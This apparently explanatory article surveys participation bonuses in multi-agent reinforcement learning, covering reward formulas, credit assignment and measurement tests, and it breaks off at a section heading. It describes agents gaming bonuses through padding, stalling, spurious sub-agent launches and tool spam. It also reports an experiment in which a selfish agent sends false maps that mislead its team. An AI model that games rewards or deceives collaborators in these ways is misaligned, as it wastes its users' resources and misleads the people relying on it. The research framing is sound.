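# Participation bonuses in multi-agent reinforcement learning: designing them and checking what they teach

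## What a participation bonus is

A participation bonus is extra reward that a designer gives a learning agent for taking part in an interaction, such as sending a message, helping another agent, handing work to a sub-agent, calling a tool or getting a reply. The agent receives it on top of the task reward, which is the reward for the outcome the designer wants. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Designers add participation bonuses because agents that learn together on the task reward alone often fail to discover that interacting would help. The drawback is that training strengthens whatever earns reward, and an agent can often earn a participation bonus without being useful to anyone.

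### A scout, a runner and four doors

In a simple example game, a scout sees which of four doors hides a prize. A runner does not see this, but only the runner can open a door. At each step, either the scout sends the runner a message or the runner opens a door. The team gets a reward of 1 if the runner opens the right door and nothing for a wrong one. The episode (one play of the game from start to finish) ends when the runner opens a door or after 20 steps, whichever comes first. The team also gets a participation bonus of 0.1 for every message the scout sends.

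Games of this kind have a standard description, which Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, set out in full. A stochastic game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, a reward function for each player, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the door game the state comprises the position of the prize, the messages so far and the number of the step. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Learning means adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

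R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The door game has γ = 0.95, so a prize counts as 1 if won on the first step, 0.95 if won on the second, and about 0.38 if won on the twentieth.

The runner has to act without knowing the whole state, which is called partial observation. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* formally describes a team in this position as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, each agent acts on its own local observations, and the team receives one joint reward. A solution is a joint policy made up of one local policy per agent.

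The joint reward makes the problem cooperative in the sense of that 2024 introduction. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that messages matter in such games because they let agents pool what each has seen. A runner that hears nothing has one chance in four.

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others. A solution therefore usually means a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium can still give poor results. For example, without the bonus, the runner might open a random door on the first step while the scout's policy is to send random messages whenever it can. The scout cannot improve the result alone because the runner does not wait, and the runner cannot because the messages carry no information. The pair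 has only a one-in-four chance of the prize, although both would do far better if they changed together.

### What the bonus can count

With a bonus, the reward at each step becomes

r = r_task + λb

where b measures participation and λ, the bonus weight, sets the price of one unit of it. In the door game b is 1 on a step when the scout sends a message and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.1. Designers have chosen b in quite different ways.

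A count of messages is the crudest choice, since it rises with every message whatever the content. The designer can instead reward the effect of a message. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives agents the reward αe + βc, where e is the reward from the environment and c is the agent's causal influence on the others. (Dividing by α gives the form above, with λ = β/α.) The paper applies the measure first to ordinary actions and then to messages. For messages, it compares two probability distributions over the other agent's next action. The first is the distribution given the message the agent sent, and the second is the average over all the messages it might have sent in that situation. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs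 from another.

Suppose the scout in the door game has four symbols, one for each door, and the runner always opens the matching door. The runner opens each door with probability 1/4 averaged over the symbols, but opens one door with certainty given a particular symbol. The divergence is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39. If the runner ignores the scout, the divergence is 0, however many messages the scout sends.

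A designer can also give a bonus for cooperative acts. In Cleanup, one of the games Jaques and colleagues used, agents collect apples whose supply depends on someone cleaning a river. The designer could give agents a bonus each time they clean.

In teams of language models, b often concerns delegation. An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task and hands the parts to other model instances, its sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company Moonshot, gives the orchestrator's reward as

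r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the task reward, r_parallel rewards launching sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the sub-tasks they complete. r_parallel is meant to counter serial collapse, in which the orchestrator ends up doing all the work itself, one step at a time.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewards the quality of delegation rather than its quantity. Each agent receives a score for its own success plus λ times the success rate of the sub-agents it launched. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task and launches four sub-agents, three of which succeed, receives 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.3. It would receive the same score if six of eight sub-agents succeeded, so launching more of them does not in itself increase the bonus.

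In addition, b can count tool calls, such as web searches or program runs, and replies from people or other agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the rewards in this literature into eight families, including rewards for tool use, for contributions to a debate and for orchestration. The larger systems usually mix several.

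These measures differ in how easily an agent can inflate them. An agent can raise a count of messages, tool calls or launched sub-agents by itself. Influence and replies require a response from someone else, which makes empty participation harder, but a response doesn't necessarily mean the participation helped. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and a provocation can draw as many replies as a good answer.

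Designers still choose λ largely by trial and error. In the works Zhang reviewed, they had tuned every such mixture of rewards by hand. The weight can also change over time. Jaques and colleagues raised theirs gradually during training, while *Kimi K2.5* describes lowering both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero.

### Who receives the bonus

A bonus can go to the agent that earned it or to the whole team. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses individual bonuses. Each agent receives the shared team reward plus a weight times its own influence on the others, so teammates can receive different totals on the same step. The door game's bonus is shared, so each message adds 0.1 to the runner's reward even though only the scout can send one.

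When agents share every reward, whatever raises one agent's return raises everyone's. With an individual bonus, an agent may raise its own return through behaviour that lowers a teammate's. For example, if only the scout received the 0.1, the runner, which decides when to open the door, would gain nothing by waiting for more messages once it knew which door to open. A shared bonus keeps the agents' interests aligned, but it also rewards agents for their teammates' participation, which makes it harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions mattered.

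The distinction is less clear among language models. *Kimi K2.5* describes a system in which only the orchestrator learns. Its sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, so the bonus can change only the orchestrator's behaviour. Gandhi and colleagues compute a separate reward for every agent, based on its own result and those of the sub-agents directly below it. But all these agents are instances of one model and training updates their shared parameters, so a bonus earned by one instance can change how every other instance behaves.

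### Invented signals and ready-made language

The evidence on participation bonuses comes from two kinds of experiment. In the older kind, small neural networks start with no language and develop signals during training, which is called emergent communication. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, describe the most common arrangement. A sender sees an object and passes symbols to a receiver, which must identify the object, often from several candidates. The symbols have no meaning at first, and the agents settle on meanings as they play. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) notes that sending messages usually carries no penalty, so only the reward limits how much the agents send. The door game is an experiment of this kind with a time limit.

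Experiments like these let a researcher control exactly who knows what and check whether a symbol corresponds to anything. But Bailey and colleagues caution that the field relies heavily on small models and simple environments, which may limit how well its conclusions generalize.

Unlike agents in the classical setting, language-model agents already have a natural language from pretraining, as Chen and colleagues stress. A language-model scout can write "door three" on its first attempt, but it may still need to learn when a message is worth sending or a task is worth dividing. Zhang adds other differences, including that one action may be a whole paragraph, a tool call or the launch of a new agent, and that the number of agents can itself be a learned decision. Moonshot has reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5.

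Results from signalling games apply only partly to teams of language models. In a signalling game, a bonus may help the agents develop a code, but language models can already communicate, so a bonus mostly changes how much they do it. The unit of participation is also harder to define for language models, because a message in English can be one word or a thousand, while a symbol in a signalling game has a fixed size.

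### Group-relative training

Much of the language-model work uses group-relative training, which scores each attempt against the others in a group of attempts at the same prompt. The best-known method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the reward and compared each attempt with the prediction, but GRPO doesn't use that network. An attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces messages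 in a successful attempt that didn't contribute to its success. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, as *RePO* (2025) points out, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

A participation bonus changes that last case. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but three earn a bonus of 0.1 for launching a sub-agent. Those three now have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77, so training pushes the model towards launching sub-agents even though no launch led to a success. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 leaves these advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight. Under GRPO in this form, a small λ therefore does not weaken the push on prompts where every attempt gets the same task reward. The training objective in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a smaller bonus does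 give a smaller push. Gandhi and colleagues also leave out the division, and compare each agent's reward with the average that the top-level agents earned in the other attempts.

### The side effects at issue

Several kinds of unwanted behaviour can arise when participation itself pays, or when a team shares its reward:

- An empty message changes nothing that its receiver does or believes.
- Padding is length or repetition that raises a score without adding information.
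- Stalling prolongs an interaction because each further step earns something.
- A lazy agent contributes almost nothing and still collects the team's reward.
- Spurious parallelism is the launching of sub-agents that do no useful work, because launching them earns reward.
- Tool spam consists of redundant calls that an agent makes for the sake of the payment per call.
- Attention-seeking draws replies that are of no benefit to the people or agents who write them.

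Zhang found published reports of padding, lazy agents, spurious parallelism and tool spam in language-model teams, but fewer direct measurements. Any of these behaviours can also become a habit, which continues after the bonus ends or appears in situations where the designer never rewarded it.

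## Deciding whether the agents need a bonus

Designers usually consider a participation bonus after training on the task reward alone has failed in one of two ways. Either the agents never discover that interacting would help, or one of them learns to leave the work to the others. Other changes can also fix these failures, and some avoid the side effects of a bonus.

### The joint exploration problem

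At the start of training in the door game, the scout picks symbols at random and the runner picks doors at random. Cope and McBurney (2024) analysed this situation for each agent in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*. A random symbol gives no information about the right door, so the runner has a 25% chance of opening it whether it chooses the door that matches the symbol, always chooses door one or guesses. If the runner picks at random, its chance is also 25% whichever symbol the scout sends, so neither agent can raise the team's reward by changing its behaviour alone.

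The joint exploration problem can make agents unlearn good signals, as Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) described in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A sender earns reward for a useful message only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. If the receiver doesn't, training discourages the sender from using that message again.

A scout that happens to favor the right symbol slightly is often not enough to break the deadlock. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why. If one action is clearly best without any message, the receiver does better to ignore messages that are only slightly informative. Suppose the prize lies behind door one 40% of the time and behind each of the other three doors 20% of the time. The runner can then win 40% of games by always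 opening door one. Following the scout's symbol to another door is better only if the scout sends the right symbol more than 40% of the time (with its errors spread evenly), compared with 25% by chance. Designers also often reward randomness in the agents' choices to keep them exploring, which makes the scout's symbols less informative.

The gap is wider when the speaker has to give up a reward to send a signal. Cope and McBurney call this reward u. If the team has settled on the best strategy without communication, a signalling strategy does better only if the listener's accuracy after a signal exceeds u + 1/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of possibilities. With four doors and u = 0.3, accuracy has to jump from 25% to more than 55%, although perfect signalling would earn 1 and silence only 0.55. The proof assumes a greedy optimizer that keeps the better of two strategies, so it applies less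 directly to reinforcement learning.

Eccles and colleagues measured how often agents fail to learn to communicate. In one task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum. With the task reward alone, none of 50 runs led to useful communication, and the agents' final reward was 0.1, the same as they could earn without a channel. In a longer game called Treasure Hunt, one agent could find the treasure but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search four tunnels. Here 28% of 50 runs beat the best result possible without communication. The researchers also observed that once agents began to use the channel meaningfully, they could find at least a locally optimal code, which suggests that agents mainly need help getting started.

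Language models don't have to invent a code, but they can still explore too little when making decisions such as whether to launch a sub-agent. Zhang points out that you can't tell from recorded attempts what a launch adds at a given point unless the model sometimes launches there and sometimes doesn't. An orchestrator in serial collapse, the failure that Moonshot's launch reward targets, rarely launches sub-agents, so its attempts rarely provide that comparison.

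### Lazy agents under a shared reward

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the lazy agent problem and found that a shared reward can discourage an agent from trying. In their example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so it learns to stop shooting and never improves.

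In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a language-model system in which two agents take turns working on a mathematics problem. A meta-thinking agent breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The agents share model parameters and differ only in their instructions. The only reward is for the final answer, and a multi-turn version of GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage.

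Agents that take turns can still become lazy, even though each has to build on the other's last turn. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or just summarized or copied its partner's response.

The researchers measured each agent's influence by suppressing the model's attention to the tokens of one dialogue step, in every layer and attention head. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the next step with and without the suppression. A small divergence means that the suppressed step hardly affected the next one.

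Before training, both agents had substantial influence, and the pair scored 75.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had far less influence than its partner, and the score was 74.4%. An instruction discouraging trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. During a training run, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while its partner's grew.

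The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so it is weak evidence of harm. In fact, ReMA training raised the pair's average over seven mathematics benchmarks. The more important comparison is with a single agent trained by ordinary GRPO, which did better than the ReMA pair:

| System | Average score, 7-billion-parameter model | Average score, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
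| Two agents, ReMA training | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent, GRPO training | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR training | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The last row is the researchers' remedy, which addresses a flaw in the training objective. Multi-turn GRPO divides each attempt's update by its number of turns so that long attempts don't dominate. Suppose two successful attempts continue from the same point, one with two turns in total and the other with six. Each turn of the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6, so training reinforces the short attempt's turns three times as strongly, other things being equal. Lazy attempts had fewer turns early in training, so the division favored them. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also favors short attempts among failures, but this seems wrong, because the division makes training discourage a short failure's turns more strongly.

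Dr. MAMR removes the division and adds two terms to each step's advantage. The first measures the step's influence by comparing the probability of the next step with and without the current step in the history, then averaging the result over similar steps in other attempts. The second applies to restarts. Longer dialogues give the reasoning agent more chances to be misled by its own earlier mistakes, so it can discard its previous outputs and start again. The term rewards the agent if discarding them makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and penalizes it in the opposite cases.

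The study shows that a fault in the learning rule can look like a lack of incentive. It doesn't show that a designer can do without a participation bonus, because the influence term is itself one. On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3 with the full method, 50.6 without the restart term, 47.9 with the division by turns kept, and 45.3 without the influence term. All these results come from mathematics problems and one family of fairly small models.

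### Alternatives to a bonus

If the problem is laziness, the designer can change how the agents share credit for the task reward. Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to express the team's expected return as a sum of one value per agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a two-agent team's outcome with the outcome when one agent is removed. An agent whose removal changes nothing earns no credit. The method often improved mathematical reasoning, although the gains varied across models and datasets.

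Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, applied the idea to web research in a method called LEAD-RL. A main agent sends sub-agents out to search, and they return reports. The only team reward is for a correct final answer, with no bonus for delegating. During training, a separate model judges each report as helpful, neutral or harmful, based on the evidence that the sub-agent found and the reference answer. It does not see the team's final answer. The label determines how much of the team's advantage A the sub-agent receives:

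- helpful: max(A, 0)
- neutral: A
- harmful: min(A, 0)

If the team fails and A is −0.6, a sub-agent with a helpful report receives 0 instead of a penalty. If the team succeeds despite a harmful report, the sub-agent that wrote it gets no credit. The method also divides each sub-agent's advantage by the number of sub-agents with nonzero advantages, so launching more sub-agents does not automatically produce a larger update.

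On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, LEAD-RL reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 71.0% when every agent received the same team advantage. It also shortened the critical path, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, from 323 to 244 per question. Before reinforcement learning, the model already scored 72.5% and had learned to delegate through supervised fine-tuning on examples. These results are evidence that better credit assignment can improve existing delegation without a bonus, but they don't show that agents would discover delegation this way.

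Contribution-based credit doesn't solve the joint exploration problem in the door game either. If the runner ignores the scout, removing the scout leaves the team's chance of success at 25%, so the scout earns no credit whatever it sends. An alternative is to learn the messages without reward. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to turn its observation into a message and to reconstruct that observation from everyone's messages combined. A scout trained this way would tend to use a different symbol for each door, because that makes its observation easier to reconstruct. The runner would then have a reason to listen from early in training.

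Yoshida and Taniguchi tested the reconstruction method where the sender gains nothing by communicating. In one task, two agents each chose left or right and earned their own reward for the correct choice, but only one of them could see which was correct. Agents that learned their messages from reward did no better than agents without a communication channel. With the reconstruction method, the pair came close to the maximum total reward of 2. The method also helped in a grid game where a stationary agent could see buried rewards that only its partner could collect. Performance fell sharply when they replaced the trained agents' messages with random ones, so the agents were using the messages' content.

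When both agents had to choose correctly to earn anything, they still learned messages from reward, though more slowly and with a lower final score. The joint exploration problem can therefore be overcome in small tasks. But these experiments had only two agents, and the grid game offered 20 symbols for 16 locations, enough to transmit everything the sender saw. In a richer task with a narrow channel, agents might send details that don't matter. Eccles and colleagues make a similar point about rewarding informative messages.

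Cope and McBurney solve this by letting the environment send some useful signals. If 20% of the symbols in the door game came from a reliable outside source and the rest from a random scout, a symbol would be right 40% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4). The runner would gain by following the symbols, and the scout could then gain by imitating the reliable ones. In their resource-collecting game, agents that could imitate one of the environment's five signals finished with an average reward of 11.9, compared with 9.8 for agents that could imitate none. Agents that could imitate all five improved earliest but reached only 8.5, probably because they couldn't tell a teammate's signal from a resource's.

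A designer can also choose tasks that an agent cannot do alone. Gandhi and colleagues, who used no bonus on two of their three benchmarks, trained a small model on crafting puzzles with a context limit of 8,000 tokens. A single agent solved 24% of the test puzzles and none of the hard ones. An agent that could delegate parts of a puzzle to new copies of itself solved 95%, including 88% of the hard ones. But requiring cooperation isn't enough by itself. The digit-sum task also required communication, and agents trained on the task reward alone failed in all 50 runs. One important difference is that the language model could already delegate to some extent before training, while the digit-sum agents started without a signalling code.

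### A test to run before adding a bonus

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a delegation bonus is most useful when the initial model delegates too little, and that a designer can set λ to zero when it already delegates enough. They don't define "enough" numerically. For the crafting puzzles, they used no bonus because the untrained model could already solve at least a few tasks by delegating.

A designer can test this by running the starting model on a sample of training tasks and counting the attempts in which interaction contributed to success. The designer should also rerun some of these attempts with the messages scrambled or the sub-agents removed, and compare the results with those of a single agent. Counting messages or launches isn't enough. Before Wu and colleagues did any training, their starting model scored 58.0% on BrowseComp with sub-agents and 59.0% without them, so a high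 launch rate would not have shown that the sub-agents were useful.

The agents may not need a bonus if they already interact usefully often enough, and how often is enough depends on the training method and budget. In group-relative training, the task reward can favor useful interaction only if some attempts in a group contain it and those attempts get more reward than the others. If each attempt independently has probability p of containing useful interaction, a group of eight contains at least one such attempt with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 8% for p = 1% and 34% for p = 5%. Over 1,000 prompts, a rate of 1% would give about 77 groups with an example to reinforce. A rate of 0.01% would give fewer than one, and the agents would need a bonus or one of the alternatives.

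For agents without a language, Eccles and colleagues provide two more direct measures. Listener power is the reward that the best possible listener could earn with the current speaker, minus the most it could earn without messages. Speaker power is the reward that the best possible speaker could earn with the current listener, minus what a random speaker would earn. Both are zero at the start of the door game. If the scout sent the right symbol 40% of the time, listener power would rise to 0.15 (ignoring the discount), but speaker power would stay at zero until the runner began to respond. In the digit-sum runs that used only the task reward, both measures stayed low throughout training.

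The designer should repeat the measurements during a short training run on the task reward alone. Both ReMA agents contributed before training, so a check at the start would have missed the problem that appeared during training. If useful interaction starts at a good rate and then declines, the designer should look for a fault in the learning rule or in how credit is shared before adding a bonus. If useful interaction occurs often enough for the task reward to reinforce it, and its rate holds or rises, the agents don't need a bonus.

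## Paying agents to send and heed messages

If agents rarely exchange useful messages, the designer can reward them for sending any message, for sending messages that depend on what the speaker saw, for changing what the listener does, or for moving the listener's belief towards the truth. The later rewards in this list are harder to earn with empty messages, but the designer needs to know more to compute them.

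### The cheapest way to earn each bonus

To see how the schemes differ, suppose the scout in the door game also sees a number from 1 to 4 on the wall, which has nothing to do with the prize. The table gives the average bonus per message under each scheme, before multiplying by λ. The second column of figures is the mutual information between the message and what the scout saw, which measures how much the message reveals. The third is the Kullback–Leibler measure of influence, and the fourth is the rise in the probability the runner assigns to the right door. A runner that "obeys" opens the door matching the symbol.

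| What the agents do | Sending | Depends on what the scout saw | Changes the runner's action | Moves belief towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout always sends the same symbol | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scout sends random symbols, runner obeys | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Scout sends the wall number, runner ignores it | 1 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Scout sends the wall number, runner obeys | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
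| Scout sends the right door, runner obeys | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

Only the agents in the last row find the prize more than a quarter of the time, and the belief bonus is the only bonus that distinguishes them from the other agents.

A bonus for sending is the easiest to earn because any symbol qualifies. At the original rate of 0.1 per message, 19 random messages earn about 1.2 after discounting, which is more than the prize is worth. The runner shares the bonus, so it gains by waiting.

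The scout can also earn a bonus for dependence on its own by encoding some feature of what it sees, and the easiest feature to encode may be irrelevant. A bonus for influence also requires the runner to react, but any reaction counts. The easiest way to earn a bonus based on belief is to persuade the runner. A scout that speaks English and knows the right door could invent evidence for it and earn as much as it would by telling the truth.

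From easiest to hardest to earn, the bonuses are therefore sending, dependence, influence and belief. How hard influence is to earn depends on the listener. If the designer also rewards the runner for reacting, the two agents can earn both bonuses with an arbitrary code, and influence becomes nearly as easy to earn as dependence.

### Separate terms for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues' agents failed in all 50 digit-sum runs when trained on the task reward alone. The researchers also tried giving the speaker an incentive to send messages that depend on what it observes, and the listener an incentive to react to them. They put both incentives in the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, rather than in the reward. Training can then adjust the agents' policies directly to improve each term, so the agents don't have to discover how by trial and error.

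The speaking term starts from the mutual information between the message m and the speaker's history x:

I(m, x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H is entropy, a measure of randomness. The mutual information is highest when the speaker uses all its symbols equally often overall but always sends the same symbol in the same situation. Maximizing it directly gave poor results. The researchers suspected the shape of the loss, whose gradient becomes infinite as messages become perfectly predictable. They therefore aimed for a moderate amount of randomness in each situation:

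L_speak = −E[w·H(π̄) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²]

Here π̄ is the speaker's average message policy and w is a weight. H_target was typically about half the maximum entropy. With four symbols that is 0.69, as much randomness as a coin toss between two of them.

The listening term compares the listener's action probabilities with and without the messages:

L_listen = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

In this formula, x is the listener's history and x′ is the same history with the messages removed. The researchers estimated π̄(a | x′) by feeding the listener's network zeros in place of the messages and training the output to predict the listener's actual behaviour. In the door game, a runner that opens the matching door scores |1 − 1/4| + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. A runner that always opens the door after the matching one also scores 1.5, even though it never finds the prize if the scout's symbols are correct.

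Eccles and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Most policies that do well on the two terms earn little task reward, and most ways of reacting to messages are harmful. They meant the terms only to get the agents using the channel, so that the task reward could then improve the code. The results, from 50 runs per setting, support that plan:

| Added term | Digit sum: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
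|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

A run is successful if the agents clearly earn more than they could without a channel. The order of events also fits the explanation that each term gave the other agent something to learn from. Listener power (what the best possible listener could gain from the messages) rose before speaker power with the speaking term, and after it with the listening term.

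To check that the messages mattered in Treasure Hunt, the researchers replaced them with the symbol most closely associated with a particular tunnel. In a typical successful run, the listener reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the replacement. But the code in that run was poor, because the speaker only reported whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. If it wasn't, the listener had to search the other three.

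In *An Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, Villanger and Bojesen (2024) tested whether a speaking term could replace the task reward for training messages. In their game Sequence Guess, one agent knows a sequence of three letters and sends hints to another agent, which tries to guess it. They scaled the scores so that perfect play averages 1, while the best possible average without communication is about 0.11. With discrete symbols, the agents scored 0.69 when their messages were trained on the task reward alone, 0.55 with the speaking term alone, and 0.78 with both.

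In another version, messages were continuous numbers and training signals passed directly from the guesser to the speaker. There, the speaking term alone did better than the combination, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.92. The researchers suggest that one continuous message could carry the whole answer, so the speaker didn't have to choose what to include. When a message can't hold everything the speaker sees, the speaker needs the task reward to learn what to include.

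### Rewarding causal influence

Jaques and colleagues added up their influence bonus over all the listeners. For speaker k, it is

c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

where a_j is the next action of listener j, m_k is the speaker's message and s_j is what the listener observes. The second distribution is counterfactual, averaging over the messages m̃ that the speaker might have sent:

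p(a_j | s_j) = Σ_m̃ p(a_j | m̃, s_j) p(m̃ | s_j)

Averaged over many steps, the bonus equals the mutual information between the speaker's messages and the listener's actions.

The researchers used two social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but the group does better if everyone cooperates. Each of the five agents received a reward of 1 for every apple it collected. In Cleanup, agents can't pick apples while they are cleaning the river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply.

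They tested three versions of the bonus. One rewarded influence through ordinary actions and another rewarded influence through messages. The third also used actions, but each agent estimated its influence with a learned model of the others instead of having access to their policies. The figures are the group's total reward at the end of training:

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
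| With influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| With influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| With influence estimated by a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Agents with a message channel but no influence bonus also earned less reward than the influence agents for most of training. These results are for the best settings the researchers found, with five random seeds each. The researchers left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer picker raises the group's total reward.

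Agents sometimes influenced others by using their actions as signals. In one Cleanup run, an agent trained with the bonus learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its movement signalled to a neighbor that there were apples outside the neighbor's view.

Influence through actions can be harmful, but Jaques and colleagues argued that influence through messages avoids this problem. Agents in these games can fine each other 50 points, and the victim can't ignore a fine as it can a message. In the message experiment, each agent had one policy for messages and another for actions, and only the message policy received the influence bonus. The action policy learned only from the reward for apples, so a listener should react to a message only when doing so helps it collect more. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no task reward.

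Two findings are consistent with this argument. A speaker's influence was above its own average on fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by others also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since agents that learned well overall may have become better at both listening and picking.

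### When listeners follow useless or harmful messages

Letting a listener ignore messages protects against empty ones only if following them lowers the listener's reward and the listener is still learning. In the door game, obeying random symbols doesn't reduce the runner's chance of winning, so the task reward gives it no reason to stop, and the scout could go on earning the full influence bonus for noise. If the prize were behind door one more often than behind the others, the runner would win less often by obeying, and training would teach it to ignore the scout.

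The protection also disappears if the designer rewards the listener for reacting. With a listening term, the runner gains from any consistent response, even if the symbol carries no information about the prize. If the scout also has an influence bonus, the two can collect both bonuses with an arbitrary code. They would abandon the code only if it lost them more task reward than the bonuses provide. The listening term worked for Eccles and colleagues when the speaker had only the task reward, so the risk comes from rewarding both agents for the same reaction, not from rewarding the listener alone.

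The influence bonus is useless, however, if the listener ignores every message. When Eccles and colleagues rewarded the speaker for influence, none of 50 runs of their digit-sum task led to communication, and results in Treasure Hunt did not improve significantly. The speaker seemed unable to gain any influence over the listener. They also noted that, with a fixed listener, the most influential message policy need not depend on what the speaker sees, so rewarding influence gives the listener no new reason to pay attention. It isn't clear why the same kind of bonus worked in Cleanup and Harvest, since the games, the agents and the incentives all differed.

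Conflicting interests are a more serious problem, because an agent may abuse a channel that its listeners have good reason to trust. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in three tasks with teams on a grid. In two, six agents had to cover an area and earned reward for each cell that no agent had visited. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other.

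The researchers first trained a cooperative team to maximize everyone's total reward, using messages. They then replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed frozen. Finally, they let the team resume training. The table shows average returns:

| Task | Selfish agent, unable to send | Selfish agent, frozen team | Selfish agent, retrained team | Rest of team, frozen | Rest of team, retrained |
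|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage of one side | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The ability to send messages raised the selfish agent's return by 112% to 229% while the team was frozen. To see how, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct what each cooperative agent had observed from the message it sent. When they applied this network to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false maps of the cells that agent had covered. Sending messages made no difference to the selfish agent's performance when the agents didn't compete for the same cells.

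The experiment shows that an agent can influence a listener while harming it. It doesn't show that participation bonuses cause lying, because the selfish agent had no such bonus. An influence bonus would have given the selfish agent another reason to mislead. The training method also made manipulation easier to learn than it would be by trial and error, because it used the direct effect of the agent's messages on its teammates' action probabilities.

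Retraining removed the advantage, which supports the argument of Jaques and colleagues in the long run. They warned that their argument may depend on repeated interaction, where a speaker that lies loses influence over time. A listener has no time to learn in a single encounter, and it can't learn if it is frozen, as partners often are in language-model training (the sub-agents of Kimi K2.5, for example). The retraining result is also limited because Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, and a selfish agent that kept learning might have found new lies.

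### Moving beliefs towards the truth

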